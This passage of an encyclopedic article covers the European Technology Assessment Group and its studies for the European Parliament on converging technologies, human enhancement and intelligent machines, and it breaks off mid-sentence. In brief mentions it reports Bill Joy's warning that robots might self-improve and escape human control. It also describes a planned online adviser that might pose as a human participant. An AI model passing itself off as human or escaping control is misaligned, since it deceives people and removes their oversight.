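# The European Technology Assessment Group and its studies on robotics and AI for the European Parliament

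## What the group is and how it works for the European Parliament

The European Technology Assessment Group (ETAG) is a consortium of research institutes that studies new technologies for the European Parliament. It works under contract for STOA, a panel of members of the European Parliament (MEPs). STOA first stood for Science and Technology Options Assessment, and the panel kept the abbreviation when it became the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany, coordinates the group. Since 2005 its members have written reports on subjects as different as tunnel safety and cancer therapy, including a few on intelligent machines.

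### Technology assessment and why parliaments pay for it

Technology assessment is research into the likely social, ethical, legal and economic effects of a technology, done to inform public decisions. It began in universities in the 1960s, when the long-term risks of chemical and nuclear technology were becoming clear. *Policy-Oriented Technology Assessment Across Europe* (Klüver, Nielsen and Jørgensen, 2016) describes its beginnings as a movement of academics who set out to provide alternative evidence against an establishment that would not admit its misjudgements.

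The United States Congress founded the first institution for technology assessment, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1972. *Assessing Technological Innovations* (Heyen, 2022) traces its founding to a growing awareness that technologies bring harm as well as benefit. Parliaments in Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and elsewhere in Europe later set up their own units. Nielsen and Klüver recount that, over the years, these units moved from reacting to damage towards helping to develop policy, and adopted methods from foresight, the organised study of possible futures.

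Parliaments pay for this work because elected members, unlike governments, usually cannot call on ministries full of specialists. They also have little time to study each subject themselves. DLR Projektträger, a German research management organisation that also advises the Parliament, writes in *New cooperation with EU on Foresight and Technology Assessment* (2023) that MEPs have to get to know many complex subjects within tightly scheduled session weeks, and then draft or pass laws on them.

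### The STOA Panel

STOA goes back to a report by the MEP Rolf Linkohr, which the Parliament adopted in October 1985. According to STOA's *History and mission*, work started in March 1987 as a pilot project and became permanent in September 1988.

The Panel has grown since then. Rules adopted in 2004 gave it 15 voting members: the Parliament's vice-president responsible for STOA, four members from the industry and research committee, and two from each of five other committees. By October 2015 it had 24, and the culture and legal affairs committees were also sending members (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2015). It later reached 27, nominated by eleven committees for renewable terms of two and a half years. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA)*, an online directory entry last modified in June 2026, lists 28 members from twelve committees,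 so the Panel may have grown again.

The chair, two vice-chairs and the responsible vice-president of the Parliament form a Bureau, which prepares the meetings. In October 2024 the Panel re-elected the German member Christian Ehler as chair, with Lina Gálvez Muñoz of Spain and Ivars Ijabs of Latvia as vice-chairs.

STOA's members vote on which studies to order and which events to hold, and the results go to the committees and to any other MEP who wants them. STOA does not amend bills, unlike a legislative committee, which takes up a proposal from the European Commission, appoints one of its members as rapporteur to draft a position, and votes on amendments. STOA's meetings are open to the public and any MEP may attend, but only Panel members vote.

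A staff unit inside the Parliament's research service carries out the Panel's decisions, and outside institutes, universities, consultancies and individual researchers do most of the projects under contract, according to *European Parliament* by EPTA, the network of technology assessment bodies that serve parliaments in Europe. ETAG is one of these outside contractors.

### The contracts since 2005

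The 2004 rules help to explain why ETAG is a group rather than a single institute. Until then, the Parliament had published a call for expressions of interest every three years and kept a list of organisations that wanted to bid for single projects. According to CORDIS's *New rules for Parliament's scientific and technological options assessment unit*, a public call for tenders replaced this system, and the winning contractor had to build a team of scientific institutions from several member states.

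ETAG began work in October 2005 with five institutes: ITAS, the Danish Board of Technology, the Flemish institute viWTA, Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) and the Rathenau Institute in The Hague. Most already advised a parliament in their own country.

For the next period the Parliament divided the work into eight thematic lots and invited bids from all over Europe. ETAG bid for every lot. It came first in five and second in three, according to ITAS's *The Cooperation between the European Parliament and the European Technology Assessment Group* (2009). The new contract ran for three years from the spring of 2009, with an option for a fourth. POST was no longer on the list of partners. Four institutes had joined:

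- the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) in Vienna
- Fraunhofer ISI in Karlsruhe
- the Technology Centre in Prague
- the Catalan Foundation for Research and Innovation in Barcelona

Hennen reported for ITAS in *New Framework Contract for Providing Scientific Services on TA* that the group finished its last projects under that contract in January 2014 and started work under a new one in March.

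These are framework contracts, multi-year agreements under which STOA orders individual studies through separate specific contracts. They give the contractor no monopoly. According to the official award notice for the 2018 round, the European Parliament's *Multiple framework service contract in 5 lots*, the Parliament scored bids two thirds on quality and one third on price, and signed with between two and five contractors in every lot. KIT was the only contractor to win a place in all five lots, but it shared the lot on the information society with four others. The contracts were worth 2.99 million euros in total, or 598,000 euros a lot. The notice lists the 598,000 euros for each contractor in a lot, but the total counts it only once per lot, so the contractors in a lot evidently shared one ceiling and none of them had a guaranteed sum.

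The same notice lists many topics that the information society lot might cover, including the internet of things, cloud computing, cybersecurity, electronic government and data protection. The list does not include artificial intelligence, but the Parliament marked it as non-exhaustive, and ETAG began its study of deepfakes two years later.

The current agreement dates from April 2023 and runs for five years. KIT's *Scientific Political Consulting for the European Parliament* (2023) lists members from Germany, the Netherlands, Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Norway and Portugal. Since 2009, the group has lost its members from Belgium and Spain and gained members from Norway and Portugal. The announcements from spring 2023 name only two institutes, ITAS and the Vienna institute, which confirmed in its own notice that it would remain a member (ITA, 2023).

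There is no sign of a new contract or a change of members between 2024 and 2026. ITAS still lists the group among its current advisory work in *Cross-cutting activity Knowledge transfer*, next to a citizens' dialogue held in 2025.

ETAG has competitors under the present arrangement too. In July 2023 DLR Projektträger announced its own framework contract with the Parliament's research service. It named the Danish Board of Technology, one of ETAG's founders, as one of its possible subcontractors.

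### How a study comes about

A study starts with a proposal from a parliamentary committee or a single MEP. The Panel decides, usually on a recommendation from its Bureau. It may accept a proposal, change it, merge it with another or turn it down. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* gives the four criteria in the STOA rules:

- the relevance of the subject to the Parliament's work
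- the scientific and technological interest of the proposal
- its strategic importance and its fit with the Panel's priorities
- the availability of scientific evidence on the subject

Under the 2004 rules the Panel may also ask outside scientists to evaluate a request before it goes any further.

The Parliament then places a specific contract under the framework, with a defined task and deadline. If the contract goes to ETAG, one partner takes scientific responsibility for the study. ITAS handles administration and contact with the Parliament.

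Most studies begin with a literature review and expert interviews. Researchers add other methods depending on the question and the budget. ITAS's *Completed Projects*, a list of ETAG studies from 2006 to 2021, describes one project in which the team planned to examine 15 to 20 cases of digital tools for citizen participation. Another team, working on technical aids for people with disabilities, planned to combine interviews and a survey with four scenarios and a video. For a project on long-distance transport, the researchers consulted citizens and found them willing to some extent to accept measures that would disadvantage them personally.

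An expert workshop usually follows, where outside specialists can test the draft findings. The project on nanotechnology as a substitute for hazardous chemicals ended with such a workshop. MEPs may join the experts' workshop or have a separate one. The nanomaterial safety team planned several workshops with MEPs, and the electronic voting team planned two for MEPs and experts together. The Panel also hears presentations of current and just-finished projects.

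The written result can be a briefing, an in-depth analysis or a full study. A full study normally ends with policy options, which are courses of action open to the Parliament, and their likely effects. STOA also issues an options brief of a few pages for members who will not read the whole report. Its reports carry a disclaimer that the authors alone are responsible for the content and that the opinions expressed do not necessarily represent the Parliament's official position.

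The last step, publication, can go wrong. Science|Business' *EU Parliament science panel to update rules after pharma report controversy* (2023) describes a STOA report on pharmaceutical innovation that was presented to the Panel on 19 October 2023, appeared online on 27 October and disappeared three days later. Ehler and Pernille Weiss, a Panel member and a rapporteur on the pharmaceutical reform, had sent the authors questions, mostly about method and evidence. The STOA secretariat said a clerical error had put the report online before the authors had answered. The final version, published on 23 November, included a section of questions and answers.

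Several members objected that nobody had asked for a peer review, which was the only reason the rules allowed the Panel to hold back a report. The account does not link ETAG to this report, but ETAG's studies go through the same procedure, which in 2023 left unclear whether members' questions could delay a study.

### The range of the work

*Completed Projects* has 35 entries, but a well-known study on hydrogen for industry is missing. The following entries give an idea of their range.

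| Study | Dates | Contact institute | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future energy systems | 2006–2008 | Danish Board of Technology | Modelled two ways to halve Europe's CO2 emissions (from the 1990 level) and its oil use by 2030 |
| Long-distance transport | 2006–2008 | ITAS | Built scenarios for a transport system less dependent on oil |
| Animal welfare | 2007–2009 | Rathenau Institute | Explored farm checks based on the animals' condition instead of cage size |
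| Genetic tests sold directly to consumers | 2007–2008 | ITAS | Assessed 38 websites; experts thought most tests for susceptibility to common diseases scientifically meaningless |
| Farming in developing countries | 2008–2009 | ITAS | Compared five production systems for small farmers |
| Cloud computing and social networks | 2012–2013 | Fraunhofer ISI | Analysed economic and social effects, privacy and security |
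| Newer member states in EU research programmes | 2017–2018 | Technology Centre, Prague | Tested explanations for low participation with data, a survey and interviews |

Only two of the 35 descriptions mention artificial intelligence, those of the deepfake study and of Making Perfect Life, a project on the engineering of living and thinking systems. Two more, on converging technologies and human enhancement, deal with related questions. ETAG advises on technology in general and has occasionally studied intelligent machines. The Panel's own interests have shifted more clearly towards artificial intelligence, which came first, together with other disruptive technologies, among the themes in the priorities it adopted in February 2020.

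The contacts on the list also give a rough idea of how the partners share the work. Of the 26 entries with a contact, 16 name someone at ITAS and 10 name someone at a partner institute. The contact is not a reliable guide to authorship, however. The contact for the deepfake study is an ITAS researcher, for example, but ITAS did only part of that study.

### Judging the influence of such studies

STOA's entry in the EPTA table claims that it fulfils its mission with ["generally recognized success"|S20]

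Researchers in technology assessment have tried to define what counts as impact. In the early 2000s the Europäische Akademie, a German research academy, ran a project called Technology Assessment: Methods and Impact (TAMI) with partners across Europe and money from the European Commission. Its framework counts as impact any change in what the people involved in a debate know, think or do. A study can therefore matter without changing a law, for example by giving members facts they lacked or bringing a new question into a debate.

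Changes in action are the easiest to trace. A researcher can look for a citation in a parliamentary resolution, a policy option that later appears in a legal text, or the same argument in a committee debate. To find changes in knowledge and opinion, researchers mostly have to interview members, who may not remember where they first met an idea.

Even a good trace is hard to interpret, because the Panel picks subjects that are already relevant to the Parliament's work. The stated aim of ETAG's study on food waste, for example, was to support a resolution in which the Parliament had already called for halving food waste by 2025. The study on genetic tests referred to a revision of the directive on diagnostic devices that was already under way. If a law later resembles the advice in such a study, the study may have contributed, or its authors and the legislators may have drawn on the same debate.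 Telling which would require knowing what the Parliament would have done without the study, which nobody can observe.

Attention to the group's studies is easier to document than their effect on votes. KIT, the group's coordinator, said in a 2023 announcement that the deepfake and hydrogen studies had received particular attention. This was KIT's own view, and it did not claim that the studies had affected a vote. The pharmaceutical report also received plenty of attention. The industry's European federation sent comments on it, and Weiss questioned its methods closely. However, Weiss's own draft on the reform was closer to the industry's position than the report's conclusions were.

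## 2006 to 2009: converging technologies and human enhancement

ETAG first addressed intelligent machines in a 2006 study of converging technologies, meaning the expected merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC convergence). Supporters expected each field to speed up the others. For example, faster computers had helped biologists sequence the human genome, and brain research was giving computer scientists new ideas. In 2009 ETAG published a second study, on human enhancement, the most disputed use of these technologies.

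### Two founding reports

The term NBIC comes from a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in December 2001. Its organisers, Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge, published the results in 2002 as *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. They wanted research to improve the bodies and minds of healthy people as well as cure the sick. *Technology Assessment on Converging Technologies* (Berloznik, Casert and colleagues, 2006) lists 20 advances that the participants thought possible by 2022, including fast direct links between brains and machines, control over human genetics, and robots that operate on principles compatible with human goals. The participants also predicted world peace and universal prosperity by the end of the century.

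In autumn 2003 the European Commission appointed an expert group to write a European answer to the American report. Its members were mainly social scientists, ethicists and philosophers, whereas scientists from technical fields had written most of the American report. In *Converging Technologies: Shaping the Future of European Societies* (2004), they called the American expectations unrealistic and objected to the idea that technology shapes society without society shaping technology.

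The group tied convergence to the Lisbon strategy, the EU's March 2000 plan for a competitive knowledge economy with better jobs and stronger social cohesion. Under this approach, researchers might work on traffic jams, obesity or education. The Europeans wrote about engineering "for the mind" rather than "of the mind", the phrase the Americans had used.

Berloznik and colleagues preferred the European attitude but noticed that the expert group, by focusing on social problems in general, had avoided the question of whether public research should try to improve healthy people at all.

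### The literature study: heaven, hell and down to earth

Commission officials had said at an earlier STOA workshop that they needed more information before they could set a research agenda for converging technologies. ETAG wrote a literature study, conducted four interviews, and sent the results to MEPs and experts before a new workshop.

Rinie van Est of the Rathenau Institute and three co-authors wrote the literature study. They sorted the debate using labels from the American journalist Joel Garreau. People with a heaven vision expect very fast technical progress and welcome it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a personal computer would match the computing power of a human brain by 2020, and that machines would eventually become more intelligent than people. People with a hell vision expect the same progress but fear it. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems,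 warned in 2000 that highly intelligent robots might build improved versions of themselves and escape human control.

Garreau also described a middle way, which he called "prevail" and ETAG called "down to earth". Its supporters think that people can steer technology and that nobody can know the outcome in advance. Van Est and his co-authors recommended this attitude but warned that such realists can easily keep postponing the hard questions. They credited the two extreme camps with raising those questions early.

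The report also examined whether the fields were in fact merging, using a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO and its partners. They had chosen keywords for each field and searched a database for papers with keywords from two fields. For 2003 the search produced more than 3,000 papers that combined information technology with cognitive science, and almost 600 that combined it with biotechnology. Nanotechnology and materials science each shared about 150 papers with information technology. All four overlaps had grown since 1999, and the one with nanotechnology had grown fastest.

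These figures show contact between the fields, but they are weaker evidence of convergence. The researchers compared each overlap with its size in 1999, not with the growth of the fields, so part of the increase may come from growth in the total number of papers. A shared keyword also does not prove that one field has helped another.

The study therefore applied a stricter test from the European expert group, under which two fields converge only if each makes progress possible in the other. It found examples in both directions for every pair it examined. However, it concluded that computer scientists hardly used the newest insights about the mind in practical applications, even though cognitive science and information technology had by far the most shared papers of any pair. It also reported that experts doubted whether a computer would understand and answer human speech within 50 years,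 which today's chatbots can already do.

### Four interviews

Robby Berloznik, director of the Flemish institute viWTA, and the journalist Raf Casert interviewed four people for what they called a vision assessment.

James Hughes was executive director of the World Transhumanist Association. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome their biological limits. Hughes saw no difference between therapy and enhancement, arguing that birth control also changes a healthy body to give people a choice. He argued that Europe would have to follow if Asian countries enhanced their populations. But he also considered preventing catastrophe more important than individual liberty, and asked for regulation to ensure safety and access.

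The other three each wanted Europe to concentrate on something different. Josephine Green, a director at Philips Design, proposed making energy and sustainability the single guiding idea of European research, because Europe had no customer for new technology as large as the American military. Thierry Gaudin, a French engineer who had run a foresight centre at the research ministry, wanted technology that shows people the effects of their own behaviour. He said that putting a measuring device in a polluted river reduces pollution because people start to regulate themselves.

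Susan Greenfield, a British neuroscientist, compared enhancement to an arms race, in which people want a better memory mainly to outdo other people. She also asked whether the 20,000 pounds spent on a brain implant for a Parkinson's patient should have gone to nursing care for hundreds of others.

Four people are too few to represent European opinion, and the study presents its interviews with them as journalistic portraits. But the interviews gave MEPs a committed supporter's case for enhancement, along with several reasons to spend public money elsewhere.

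### The workshop in Parliament

Dorette Corbey, a Dutch MEP, chaired the workshop on the afternoon of 27 June 2006. The attendance list has eight MEPs on it. The 13 invited experts included Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Wolfgang Bibel, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research in Germany. Van Est told them: ["This is all the participation we have in Europe."|S1]

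The liveliest dispute was about exponential growth. In the literature study's version of Moore's law, the computing power that a given sum of money buys doubles every 18 months, so it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/1.5) in *t* years, which is about a million in 30 years and a billion in 45. Kurzweil extended this curve to a point he called the singularity, when machines of superhuman intelligence keep multiplying their abilities and nobody can predict what happens next.

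Most speakers did not believe in it, at least for the foreseeable future. Hugo De Man, a chip engineer from Leuven, said that nothing grows exponentially forever and that the industry would reach physical limits in the next 10 or 20 years. Bibel remarked that many things, such as the European Parliament, do not behave exponentially. Bostrom said that even if chips kept improving at the same rate, society might not be able to cope with more technical change than it had in the past century. Helge Ritter, a German specialist in neural computation, thought the important thing was to prepare for the end of exponential growth.

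De Man's objection leaves more room for Kurzweil's forecast than it seems to, because computing power would still grow by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 if it doubled every 18 months for another 10 to 20 years. The forecast also depends on how much computing power intelligence needs, and whether computing power is enough. The published account of the debate covers neither point. The MEP Malcolm Harbour came closest when he noted that people use a technology differently once its capacity becomes so cheap that they no longer notice the limits, as had already happened with data storage.

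Another objection to Kurzweil in the literature study is that the neurons in a brain develop together with the thinking they support, so nobody can simply copy a mind from one machine to another like a program. This counts against moving human minds into computers, but it does not rule out building an intelligent machine by other means.

Corbey concluded that the development might ["not be as exponential as some might fear"|S1]. She found the heaven and hell visions useful for getting attention but too simple as descriptions. She left STOA four questions to work on:

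- Who is in the driving seat of converging technologies?
- Where are these technologies heading, and how far can anyone contain them?
- What are their values, and how do they affect society?
- How can the debate involve the public and build trust between society, scientists and developers?

The study ends with these questions and with separate recommendations from the experts, rather than agreed policy options. Bibel and Bostrom, for example, both wanted less bureaucracy in EU research funding.

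### What counts as human enhancement

Christopher Coenen, one of the experts at the 2006 workshop, was the first author of ETAG's next study on the subject, *Human Enhancement* (Coenen, Schuijff and colleagues, 2009). He and his colleagues agreed with the earlier study that the debate needed a middle ground and a public forum. The team, mainly from ITAS and the Rathenau Institute, reviewed the literature and held two expert meetings in 2008, one on ethical, medical and social questions and one on regulation.

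Coenen and colleagues defined human enhancement as a modification ["aimed at improving individual human performance"|S2] through a scientific or technical intervention in the body. They excluded education, exercise and ordinary tools, because a term that included them would be too broad to be of use to legislators. They also left out aims such as improving the species, so they could judge an intervention separately from the ideology around it.

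Many earlier writers had defined enhancement as whatever goes beyond therapy. Coenen and colleagues let the two overlap:

| Intervention | Classification |
|---|---|
| Treating a disease or injury to restore the earlier condition | Not an enhancement |
| Treating a disease or injury with effects beyond the earlier condition | Therapeutic enhancement |
| Changing an inborn characteristic that counts as a disease or a cause of one | Therapeutic enhancement |
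| Changing an inborn characteristic that people find undesirable | Non-therapeutic enhancement |
| Using medical methods for a purely non-therapeutic purpose | Non-therapeutic enhancement |
| Using non-medical methods to enhance | Non-therapeutic enhancement |

The definition does not depend on an idea of normal health. Someone can therefore receive an enhancement and still perform below the human average.

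Armin Grunwald, the director of ITAS, argues that the border between therapy and enhancement is unstable because doctors stop when the patient is healthy, while engineers have no such stopping point. If engineers built an artificial eye as good as a natural one, they would call it version 1.0 and start on version 2.0, which might be cheaper or add night vision. A technology that begins as a repair can therefore gradually turn into an enhancement.

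The definition covers electrodes in the brain but not, strictly speaking, a sensor cap that does a similar job from outside. The study discussed such external devices anyway, because they too could change how people and machines work together.

### Brain implants, brain-computer links and drugs

The best-established brain-related device was the cochlear implant for deaf people. A microphone and a speech processor outside the ear send signals to electrodes inside it, which stimulate the auditory nerve. Berloznik and colleagues had put the number of users at about 75,000. In deep brain stimulation, a device under the collarbone sends electrical pulses through a thin wire into the brain. Doctors used it to treat the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and were trying it for severe depression, which led the press to write about "push-button happiness".

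Brain-computer links were at an earlier stage. One man paralysed from the neck down could check his email, control a robot arm and play computer games with signals from his brain. The British researcher Kevin Warwick had electrodes implanted in a nerve in his own arm, although he was healthy. He used them to sense ultrasound, drive a wheelchair, and control a robotic hand over the internet while feeling the force at its fingertips. Other researchers were working on a chip to replace the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for memory, but Coenen and colleagues judged it far from clinical use.

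They concluded that most of these devices were still therapeutic and often left patients well below normal function. They found no real basis in research for superhuman performance through brain technology. But they expected the relationship between people and machines to change fundamentally in the foreseeable future.

The evidence for drugs was thin too. Modafinil, a medicine for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, helped tired people stay awake, but trials did not consistently show a benefit for rested, healthy adults. A review of antidepressants in healthy people found no consistent enhancing effect, though the reviewers noted that most of the trials had not looked for one. Coenen and colleagues still thought better drugs were highly probable, mainly as a by-product of research on dementia and similar diseases.

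### The case for enhancement, the case against, and the replies

Transhumanists argue that enhancement is nothing new because people have always used coffee, education and tools to do better, and that a brain implant is only the next step. Coenen and colleagues found this argument trivial and misleading because a new means to an old end can make a moral difference. Unlike coffee, a device that controls mood at the push of a button would change what self-control means.

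A stronger argument is that people have a right to decide about their own bodies and brains. The authors accepted this wherever an enhancement harms neither the user's health nor other people, but they doubted that competition would leave the decision free. Once enhancement is normal at work, an employee who refuses it may fall behind. The authors also said that the claim that a revolution in human abilities is close distracts from how few enhancements had been shown to work in healthy people.

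The US President's Council on Bioethics had warned in *Beyond Therapy* (2003) of a society like the one in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where people live cheerful but empty lives. The council thought parents, patients and companies could bring this about through many separate decisions, without a dictator. Coenen and colleagues replied that the council used the novel polemically and neglected the possible role of states and armed forces. Military agencies were arguably the main public funders of research that openly aimed to enhance healthy people.

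Other critics did fear that governments might use drugs and implants to control behaviour. The authors thought few people shared this fear, but they took it seriously because some of the technologies under discussion could directly influence emotions and social behaviour.

They also criticized both supporters and opponents for attracting attention with visions of the distant future, because the resulting debate diverts money and expertise from more urgent questions. But they argued that ignoring the visions would not help, because they influence which research gets funded.

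### Five strategies and a proposed European body

Coenen and colleagues expected European rules on medicines and medical devices to apply to most enhancement drugs and to brain implants. These rules cover safety and effectiveness, but not fairness between users and non-users or who is liable when a person acts under the influence of an implant.

The authors considered five strategies for the EU and rejected the two extremes, a total ban and laissez-faire. Their discussion of law and regulation suggests why. A ban would be hard to define, because the same drug or implant can treat one person and enhance another, and it would override personal freedom even where nobody is harmed. Laissez-faire would leave the existing gaps in the law. The experts at the second meeting saw a role for self-regulation by doctors, but did not expect it to stop those who would fulfil any wish if paid.

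The remaining three strategies were viable in the authors' view:

- **Reasoned pro-enhancement:** the EU accepts enhancement in principle and gives reasons for its policy.
- **Reasoned restrictive:** the EU limits enhancement and gives reasons for the limits. The experts discussed a strict version that would allow these technologies only to prevent serious disease, with the patient having to prove the need.
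- **Case by case:** the EU judges each technology separately. In the experts' version, doctors and researchers would agree on guidelines and set up advisory committees, perhaps with a few binding laws.

All three would require agreed criteria for deciding what to permit, fund or forbid, and the EU had none. The authors therefore proposed a European body to develop them, either a temporary committee of the Parliament or a Commission working group with MEPs as members. Both forms had precedents in human genetics and genetic testing.

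The body was to monitor new technologies, assess their risks and effects, and prepare a public dialogue. It was also to advise on whether the EU should fund research that might disrupt society, and to define how far member states could act independently. It was to concentrate on emerging technologies and visible social trends, and to follow the more radical visions without letting them dominate its work.

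STOA held a workshop on the study in February 2009, before the manuscript was finished in May, and another on 26 April 2012. It is unclear whether the Parliament or the Commission ever set up the proposed body. The Parliament returned to enhancement in 2017, in a resolution on robotics.

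## 2009 to 2012: Making Perfect Life and the study of intelligent machines

In September 2009, four months after Coenen and colleagues finished the enhancement study, ETAG began a project called Making Perfect Life. Its subject was bio-engineering in a broad sense, including attempts to redesign living things and to build machines with lifelike abilities. One of the project's four parts dealt with robots and artificial intelligence. The project ended with a scheme for deciding when a new technology needs new rules.

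### Three phases, four fields and two trends

Rinie van Est and Dirk Stemerding of the Rathenau Institute led the project, and ITAS, the Vienna institute ITA and Fraunhofer ISI took part. The first phase lasted until November 2009. The Rathenau team met possible partners in Amsterdam on 6 October and set out the topics in an interim study, van Est, van Keulen and colleagues (2010), *Making Perfect Life*. In the second phase, up to November 2010, the partners surveyed four fields:

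- living artefacts, such as microbes with artificial genomes
- the body, including tissue grown to repair organs
- the brain, including electrodes that stimulate it and computer models that imitate it
- intelligent artefacts, the project's name for robots, software agents and other machines built to act intelligently

The survey appeared in *Making Perfect Life*, a monitoring report edited by van Est and Stemerding (2011). In the third phase, from December 2010 to September 2011, the researchers picked one development from each field that might soon cause problems for European law. Their final report, also titled *Making Perfect Life* (van Est, Stemerding and colleagues, 2012), came out in December 2012.

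The project continued ETAG's earlier work on NBIC convergence, but organised it around two trends named by the economist W. Brian Arthur. "Biology becoming technology" means engineers treat living things as machines they can repair or redesign. For example, synthetic biologists try to redesign microbes to produce particular chemicals. "Technology becoming biology" means machines acquire properties once found only in living things, as when a robot learns from experience or displays emotions.

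Van Est and Stemerding did not apply the two trends consistently. In an overview table, they put artificial intelligence under "technology becoming biology" and persuasive computing, the design of computers that influence people's behaviour, under "biology becoming technology". Two pages later, they assigned each to the opposite trend. The chapter on intelligent artefacts concluded that most of these machines have lifelike features without becoming biological in any literal sense. The main exceptions were experiments in which nerve cells from rats controlled robots.

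### A history of AI as a warning against hype

Four ITAS researchers, Knud Böhle, Christopher Coenen, Michael Decker and Michael Rader, wrote that chapter. They reviewed the literature and sent a questionnaire to experts, all of whom had coordinated EU-funded projects in the field or advised the EU at a high level. The respondents were therefore well informed, but many had an interest in continued funding.

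The chapter opens with the repeated disappointments of AI research. The field got its name from a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, where John McCarthy proposed that a machine could simulate any feature of intelligence if researchers described it precisely enough. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would beat the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and compose beautiful music, but the chess victory took about forty years.

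The two main approaches in early research were programs that manipulated symbols according to rules and neural networks, which imitate connected brain cells. Both lost support at the end of the 1960s. The number of possibilities a symbolic program had to check grew too quickly for the computers of the time, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised neural networks as a dead end. Researchers also found that computers could prove theorems more easily than they could recognise a face or cross a room, a puzzle known as Moravec's paradox.

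Funding returned around 1980 with expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. These systems were hard to keep up to date and made absurd mistakes on unusual problems, and funding fell again at the end of the decade. Meanwhile, interest in neural networks had revived, and by the early 1990s companies were using them to read printed characters and recognise speech.

ITAS gave most attention to a newer approach called situated or embodied AI. Its supporters believed that a machine needs a body and must move around in the world before it can be truly intelligent. They expected intelligence to build up from experience, as it does in a child. ITAS advised policymakers to remember the history of hype and to look at what most researchers were doing, which was making technology more comfortable to use.

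### Robots, agents and avatars

A typical industrial robot repeats one task, such as welding, inside a cage that protects the workers. A robot in a home or hospital has to find its way around, identify what needs doing and adapt to people who cannot program it. Five of the nine technical experts considered care the most promising use. Care robots already existed, such as Care-O-bot, from a German Fraunhofer institute, which could support patients as they walked and pick up objects, and Paro, a robot seal that kept elderly people company.

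The experts disagreed about whether such robots should look human. Stairs, cupboards and door handles suit human bodies, and a robot with arms can learn by copying a person's movements. But a human shape can lead people to overestimate what a robot can do, so some developers avoided it.

Software agents are programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, and avatars are figures that represent a person in a virtual world. *Making Perfect Life* predicted that the two would merge into digital doubles that could talk and carry out tasks for their owners. It also reported that behaviour matters more than appearance in whether people treat a program as a social partner, and that language matters most.

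Many of the newer agents relied on affective computing, programs that recognise, imitate or influence emotions. The experts accepted that computers could recognise some signs of emotion. They were less sure that computers should express emotions, and most denied that computers could have them. One argument was that human feelings depend on processes in a living body, so a machine could only simulate them.

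### What the European Union was funding

According to EU figures, the EU had spent over 400 million euros since 1998 on more than 120 projects on cognitive systems and robotics, 90 of which were still running at the end of 2009. By comparison, it planned to spend about 9 billion euros on all information and communication technology between 2007 and 2013. Intelligent machines were thus a small part of the programme, although the EU also funded some of this work from other budget lines.

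A panel sponsored by the US government had nevertheless concluded in 2006 that Europe, Japan and South Korea were investing much more than the United States in robotics for the private sector. It thought Europe led in robots that move through structured environments, including urban transport.

Some of the European projects raised the questions that the ITAS authors wanted the public to discuss. Researchers in one project, on emotions in online communities, planned an artificial adviser that would calm heated debates. It might appear openly as a program or pose as a human participant.

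### Who is responsible, and what people owe to machines

The chapter's legal analysis focuses on liability for robots that learn. After such a robot has spent time in a new place, its manufacturer can no longer predict what it will do, and its owner usually knows too little about robots to predict it either. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

A German study of robotics from 2001, which Decker co-wrote, had proposed a partial solution. Buyers should be able to tell learning robots from other robots, owners should be able to follow the learning process, and a tamper-proof recorder should document its main results or the signals from the sensors. According to the chapter, this proposal is difficult to carry out because a robot would have to state an if-then rule to tell its owner what it is about to learn. Expert systems contain such rules, but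 a neural network contains only numerical weights, and nobody can read the reason for a particular action from them. A recorder could therefore help to establish what the robot's sensors registered without explaining why the robot acted.

Most of the experts wanted both safe engineering and new legal or social rules. Several compared a robot's owner to a parent or pet owner, who may have to answer for behaviour that nobody fully controls. The comparison fits manufacturers less well, since they choose the learning method and sell the product. One expert thought existing law could handle the problem, and another called it nonsense to hold the machine itself responsible.

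Decker had been studying the broader question of when a robot may replace a person. In *Caregiving Robots and Ethical Reflection* (2008), he treated robots as means to human ends and examined their use in care from technological, economic, legal and ethical standpoints. His ethical analysis relied on Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may use another person merely as a means. The ITAS chapter applies the same principle to people working with machines, who must not become mere instruments and must keep the final decision.

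*Making Perfect Life* applied similar reasoning to simulated friendship. It asked whether anyone should give a companion robot to young children or people with dementia, who may not understand that it is a machine. It also warned that friendly robots could disguise a decision to hand over the care of children and the elderly to machines. But it suggested that emotional machines might help people with autism and improve the lives of some elderly people.

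Machine companions also raise privacy concerns, because they can adapt to their users only by collecting personal information. A friendly machine might persuade people to reveal more than they intended. Cameras that analyse faces and posture are more intrusive still, since they can be used to look for signs of stress from a distance.

Some researchers hoped that a military or police robot with built-in ethical rules might behave better than a frightened or angry person. Others were already discussing rights for robots. The ITAS authors saw no case for such rights at the time. They argued that as long as machines do not suffer and are not self-aware, damaging one is wrong only if it harms or degrades people or animals. They left open whether this might change, because utilitarians base moral protection on interests and feelings, which need not be limited to humans.

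More recent ITAS research on AI ethics is about how to regulate systems already in use. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carsten Orwat and colleagues examine why risks to fundamental rights are hard to assess. People can interpret these rights differently, so even a risk assessment that looks technical involves value judgements.

### Machines that read their users

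For the final report, the same four ITAS researchers studied biocybernetic adaptation. Sensors record signals such as a person's voice, facial expression, blood pressure or brain waves. A program uses these signals to infer the person's mental or bodily state, and the system changes its behaviour in response. A computer might enlarge the text on the screen when long blinks suggest that the user is tired, or a game might become harder when the player seems bored.

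Inferring mental states from bodily signals is the technology's weak point, because one signal can correspond to several states. Raised blood pressure, for example, may indicate stress or just a challenge. The problem is worse in surveillance. To test a system for detecting criminal intent, researchers would need measurements from people who really had such intent, since actors might show different signs. One developer told the ITAS team that the technology could produce only a crude picture of the mind, but that people would have reason to worry if others could see even that.

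Van Est and colleagues identified three kinds of uncertainty for policymakers facing a technology like this:

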